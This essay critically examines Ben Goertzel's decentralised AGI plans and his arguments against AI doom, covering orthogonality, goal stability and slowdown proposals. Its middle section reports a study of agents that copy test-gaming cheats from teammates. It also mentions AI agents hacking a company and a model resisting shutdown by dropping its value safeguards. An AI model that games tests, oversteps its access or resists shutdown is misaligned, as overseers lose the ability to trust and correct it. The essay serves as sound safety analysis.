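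Goertzel lists other gaps himself. An attacker could watch the network's answers for a long time and use them to train an imitation. One person could pose as many independent participants. Legitimate users could ask for something terrible, and secret sharing alone would not stop them. Protection would also be weakest at the start, before the network had accumulated much that was hard to copy, which could be early in the period he considers most dangerous. A state might rebuild the network's advantages for itself. If Hyperon can run on ordinary computers, as he claims, this would be easier because the state would not need scarce hardware.

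The scheme also weakens two benefits he expects from openness. If nobody can read the controller, outsiders can't inspect the part that directs the system's reasoning. He would keep audit records and have people review the riskiest tasks, but this allows less scrutiny than open code. In ordinary open-source projects, users who distrust the leaders can also copy the code and start again without them. A network designed to resist copying would remove that option, so its members would depend more on the voting rules he has not yet worked out.

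### An experiment with cooperating agents

Nobody can test a mindplex, but researchers can observe what happens when present-day AI agents share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade tricks such as writing code to recognize the test and return the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

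Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code that labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

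Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. In these networks, all the agents followed the rules on the next problem.

The agents shared a forbidden shortcut as readily as they might have shared a good method, which is evidence against assuming that free sharing mostly spreads good ideas. Warnings also worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. ASI:Chain would use reputation and group approval to decide which contributions to trust, so a mistaken approval there could spread in a similar way. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which would have to stay secret even on an open network.

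The study doesn't refute Goertzel's claim about cooperation, because Vaid never compared cooperating agents with competing ones to see which solved more problems. The agents were LLMs without Hyperon's reasoning or memory, and they did only one kind of task. Each large network also used copies of a single OpenAI model, whereas Goertzel's argument relies on diversity. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 encountered an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. A network that mixed the two models might have resisted the cheating better, and it would test Goertzel's idea more directly.

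### Goertzel's own stake

Goertzel is recommending projects that he runs. He leads SingularityNET, is raising money for OpenBGI and, according to his profile on the TWIML podcast's site, is chief scientist of several companies in SingularityNET's ecosystem. He writes that people who play a major role in creating the network will have a privileged position for a while and will be able to profit from it. His stake is a reason to be careful with his comparisons between his network and its rivals, since he compares an unfinished design with companies whose faults are already visible. It doesn't make his arguments wrong, and he names many of their weaknesses himself.

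He also believes his own group can reach AGI first. Shapira asked whether he would turn a dial that doubled the speed of everyone's AI research. Goertzel said yes, because he expected to get there before the big companies, and doubling everyone's speed would not change the order. If he is wrong about the order, the dial would bring forward the outcome he most wants to avoid, a company or state controlling the first AGI. The LLM companies have far more measured results than Hyperon does, and he doesn't expect to raise as much money as they have. He hopes to make up the difference with volunteer developers, as Linux did, and by borrowing processing power from people's phones and laptops.

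The leading AI systems have been becoming more centralized. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that developers get more intelligence by using more computing power, data and electricity, so AI is moving into ever larger data centres. Goertzel expects Hyperon to avoid this because its reasoning, and the predictive coding he wants for its neural networks, should run well on scattered ordinary computers. If they don't, the first AGI will need a data centre that someone owns.

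## Does Goertzel defeat the argument that AGI will probably kill everyone?

The best-known version of the doom argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its claim is narrower than its title because, as a reader commented under Goertzel's reply to it, the book is only about superintelligence built with something like current technology. Current technology here means neural networks, which engineers train instead of designing piece by piece.

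*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the argument's main steps to attack them. Developers can train a network until it behaves well, but they can't predict what motives it will develop. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which gave people a love of ice cream that would have been hard to foresee. Odd motives may do little harm in a weak AI, but a superintelligence could kill everyone as a side effect of acting on them. Developers would also have to work out their safety methods on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and those methods would then have to work the first time on an AI that could.

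The usual reason to doubt that an AI with odd motives would leave people alone is that surviving and gaining control of one's surroundings help with almost any goal (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025).

The book's argument is limited to AI built with present methods, and Goertzel is building Hyperon differently. So even if Hyperon turned out kind, Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right about the AI companies. But Hyperon also contains neural networks, so part of the book's warning could apply to it.

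### An old disagreement

Yudkowsky visited Webmind, Goertzel's AI company in New York, in 2000. According to Goertzel, Yudkowsky came to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think hard about safety, but he also showed off Flare, a programming language he was developing for building AGI. A few years later Goertzel became head of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They could not reconcile their views, and Goertzel left on friendly terms.

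In his 2010 post on the "Scary Idea", Goertzel reconstructed the institute's argument. In it, someone builds an advanced AGI without a proof that it is friendly, and the AGI rapidly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. Most possible minds don't fit well with complex and fragile human values, so this one probably won't either, and it won't keep people around. Goertzel thought the conclusion followed from the premises, but he did not accept the premises. By 2026 he was predicting a rapid rise to superintelligence, so the dispute is now mainly about what goals the AI would have.

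### From possible to probable

Goertzel's main complaint in 2010 was that the institute had slid from saying AGI might kill everyone to saying it almost certainly would. He agrees that it might, and told Shapira that even an AI below human level could, for example if someone connected a coding agent to American military systems and faulty code gave it control of the weapons.

He also rejects the argument from possible minds. He grants that a mind picked at random might well care nothing for people, but says developers will instead start from human culture and give the AI some human purpose. He told Shapira that a random child wouldn't love him either, but that he raised his own children.

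This is a good answer to the 2010 argument, but the book's argument is about training. Evolution selected human minds for reproduction over millions of years rather than picking them at random, and people still invented contraception. Barnett and colleagues, whose essay first appeared on the website of the company Mechanize, have a better reply. They argue that evolution can only change genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like upbringing. For example, someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

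They add that today's models mostly behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares give this little weight, because a company that trains a model to sound friendly will get friendly talk whatever the model's motives are. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same logic, a coworker's homemade cookies could be a plot to poison the office. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about people in general, and we know much less about what we can infer from a neural network's friendly behaviour.

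Barnett and colleagues also doubt that developers will get only one try. They expect a long period in which AIs, like Microsoft today, would be hard to shut down but unable to take over the world, and they think engineers could find and fix problems during that time. Goertzel can't rely on this answer as much, because he expects that period to be short.

These replies make the book's near-certainty look unjustified, but they don't show that the risk is small. When Shapira asked Goertzel for his probability of doom, he answered "π percent" because pi is a nice number, and called such estimates a fool's game. Shapira thought the estimate mattered. If humanity will probably destroy itself without AI, a dangerous AI may be worth the risk, but if it will probably survive the century, it has time to be careful. Goertzel said he couldn't put a believable number on either danger. Yet he wants to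 speed up the right kind of AGI development partly because he thinks it would make extinction less likely, which assumes a rough comparison of the two dangers.

### Intelligence and kindness

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel called it "very dishonest and misleading", so Shapira split the issue into three claims. Goertzel thought a highly intelligent AI with terrible values is probably possible, but he was less sure that such AIs make up a large share of possible minds. Both men agreed that the important question is whether people will build one.

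Goertzel thinks the thesis distracts from that question, because a mind's values are closely connected to how the rest of it works. In his reply to the book, he cites mammals as evidence. Mammals are generally more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles, and people, who are more intelligent still, can sympathize with a wider range of creatures.

But mammals also feed and protect their young, and many live in groups, so their warmth may come from this way of life more than from intelligence. Octopuses are clever and mostly solitary. People's sympathy for other animals hasn't stopped them from farming billions in poor conditions. Goertzel's other example is that developers can influence an LLM's behaviour through training. This supports his hope that AI can learn good values, but it counts against a natural link between intelligence and kindness, because if training can push the same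 model towards different values, its intelligence doesn't determine which ones it will have.

He has also looked for an argument that a superintelligence would become compassionate even if it started out nasty, but he told Shapira that he had not convinced himself. The orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning against counting on such a change, so he accepts more of the thesis than his language suggests.

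### Open-ended minds

Goertzel thinks Yudkowsky's deepest mistake is to treat intelligence as pure optimization, the pursuit of a fixed goal by the most effective means. He prefers the theory of open-ended intelligence developed by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas. He had already discussed it in *Superintelligence* (2015), his response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this theory, a mind is a self-organizing system with two drives that partly conflict. Individuation is the drive to maintain its boundaries and identity, and self-transcendence is the drive to grow beyond what it has been.

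He argues that such a mind would be unlikely to combine a deep understanding of the universe with a stupid, unchanging obsession. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) supports him in more detail, arguing that an agent in a complex world faces an astronomical number of possible steps, and that a single goal such as making paperclips gives it too little help in choosing among them. Living things rely on many values that rule out most options in advance. An AI obsessed with paperclips would therefore be confined to a small niche.

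That is a reasonable objection to the paperclip story, but an AI could have dozens of flexible goals, none of them concerning people, and it would still need energy and materials. Shapira compared the problem to a shared game board, where one player's success can mean another's failure. Goertzel called this a "childish and irrelevant way to look at the universe" and doubted that a superintelligence would care about achieving goals or accumulating resources. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at every playground game, but that isn't what his life is about.

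The children are safe with him because he cares about them, but a superintelligence with no interest in their games might still want the land under the playground. Goertzel's own theory also makes self-preservation, the motive that worries his opponents, one of a mind's two basic drives. He later wrote in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) that evil appears when either drive gets out of balance, usually through a struggle with other systems over limited resources, which is close to the conflict Shapira had described.

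Self-transcendence is no more reassuring, because a mind that outgrows its old self could outgrow its concern for people. Goertzel thinks it would be worse to permanently fix the values that one part of society holds in 2026 inside a very powerful machine. He also doubts that anyone could, since sooner or later somebody would connect the machine to a system that grows. Designers can also build some restraint into the drives. In *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026), individuation includes respect for safety limits as well as a coherent identity. But designers have to choose to include that restraint, and a system could preserve itself without it.

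### Raising an AI

So Goertzel needs people to give the first AGIs good values. He told Shapira that this is like bringing up a child to be loving instead of training it like an attack dog, and that his three adult children turned out well. Shapira pointed out that it is hard to tell how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion was built in, and said an AI's designers would have to supply the equivalent. They would make compassion one of its main goals, design it to understand itself and others, and work with it on useful projects as it matured. He thinks this is no harder than other major feats of engineering.

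Anthropic tries something similar with its Claude models. In January 2026 it published *Claude's new constitution*, a document it uses in training. The document replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put human oversight first, because its values may be flawed in ways nobody has noticed.

The results so far are mixed. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute published a study of a testing incident in which a model took actions that it often called harmful when researchers asked about them separately. Knowing what people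 consider wrong is evidently not enough to make a model avoid it.

Goertzel could reply that Claude is an LLM and lacks the architecture he recommends. But he cites the trainability of LLMs as a sign that AI can learn values, so their failures are relevant too.

His own agent, OmegaClaw, has also misbehaved. He told Shapira that it tries to do what the user wants but sometimes completely misunderstands and does something else. It has also broken itself by rewriting its own code, so it now tests changes on a clone first. These are failures of competence, so they are little evidence about whether an AI can learn compassion. The team had not yet added the goal system that Goertzel is relying on, and he planned to start testing it in the autumn of 2026. He also said the agent is much less interesting without internet access, which makes it harder to study safely in isolation.

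### Would good values last?

An AI with good values could still lose them as it rewrote itself. Goertzel told Shapira that he had a reasonably rigorous argument, using fixed-point theorems, that a compassionate superintelligence with the right design would probably stay compassionate. A fixed point is a state that a process leaves unchanged. Goertzel didn't name a paper, but the closest match is Goertzel (2024), *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*.

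A metagoal is a goal about how to manage one's other goals. In the simplest version, the AI compares its goals at regular intervals of length N and tries to make each change smaller than the one before:

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N))

G(t) stands for the AI's goals at time t, d measures how different two sets of goals are, and c is a number below 1. Suppose c is 0.9 and the first change has size 1. The next must be smaller than 0.9, the one after that smaller than 0.81, and so on. Even an endless series of changes would add up to less than 10. The AI's goals therefore settle down, but they may end up almost ten times as far from the original goals as they were after the first change.

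In practice, new experiences would keep disturbing the goals. Goertzel expects the changes to shrink to small, continual fluctuations, and says the metagoal would prevent unlimited drift. But the condition only limits the size of each change. It doesn't return the goals to where they started, so small changes could eventually add up to a large one. He also describes a looser metagoal, which only keeps each change below a fixed size and so deliberately allows the goals to change by any amount, as long as they change slowly.

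Goertzel uses the contraction mapping theorem to argue that the system as a whole will settle down. Under the theorem, a process that brings any two points closer together will end at the same fixed point wherever it starts. He reasons that because the metagoal shrinks the changes in an AI's goals, it will also shrink the differences between two AIs. This doesn't follow, because a kind AI and a cruel one that never change their goals are both perfectly stable but never become more alike. If the theorem did apply, the two would end up with the same goals, and it would make no difference which one people had built.

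His second version, based on Schauder's theorem, avoids this problem because it allows many fixed points. But it guarantees only that a stable state exists, and that state could be cruel. The mathematics includes no term for compassion and would protect bad goals as well as good ones.

Goertzel presents this as a sketch, not a full proof, and lists seven ways it could fail. For instance, the AI might put too little effort into the metagoal or find ways around it as it changes. He also suggests that an AI might drop both kinds of metagoal if it couldn't survive or grow while following them. People trying to shut down an AI would put it in that position, which is when they would most want it to keep its values.

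Goertzel's argument is weakest for the earliest AGIs. He told Shapira that a superintelligence could simulate the effects of a change to its mind before making it, but a system near human level couldn't do this nearly as well, and he has no proof that its goals would last. Shapira worried that the early versions might drift and then settle permanently on something horrible. Goertzel replied that the main obstacle to a proof is the lack of a usable formal model of the human world. That may be right, but until someone builds one, his mathematics offers little protection at the stage when an AI's lasting values would form.

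### Guarantees and slowdowns

Goertzel doesn't think developers should wait for a proof. In May 2024 he published a post, "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept", about a paper on guaranteed safe AI by the researcher known as Davidad and many colleagues. In his metagoals paper, from later that year, he explains why he distrusts fixed safeguards. An AI that can change most of itself will often find ways around the parts it can't change, and it could persuade or bribe someone to change them. He likes Steve Omohundro's proposal to replace the world's software with code that people can formally verify, but he doubts it would guarantee safety.

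He is also suspicious of plans to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to Downes (2026), whose commentary has the same title, Amodei wrote the essay in response to an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. Downes doubted that the proposed measures would deal with that danger.

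Goertzel replied within days. He agreed that the risks are real and that companies are being careless, but he thought that sincere worry had become mixed with self-interest and elitism. He traced this to a conflict between selfish and cooperative instincts that everyone inherits from evolution and that people hide from themselves. He included himself in this and admitted to bouts of grandiosity.

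This may be a fair account of Amodei's motives, but it doesn't show whether a slowdown would help. If everyone who builds AI is prone to self-deception, that is also a reason for outside checks on all of them, including Goertzel. In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he objected on more practical grounds that stopping AGI development was nearly impossible, and that fear could drive it underground or leave a small elite in control. The first objection is weaker against Amodei, who wants to slow progress rather than stop it. The second still applies, because an agreement among the leading companies could leave them in charge.

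But a slowdown would allow more time for the work Goertzel says is missing. He complained to Shapira that the world is spending its money on copies of ChatGPT and killer robots while underfunding much easier tasks than modelling the human world, such as formalizing known mathematics. More time wouldn't change those priorities by itself, but his group could use it to find out whether OmegaClaw's new goal system works before anyone builds an AGI that depends on such a system.
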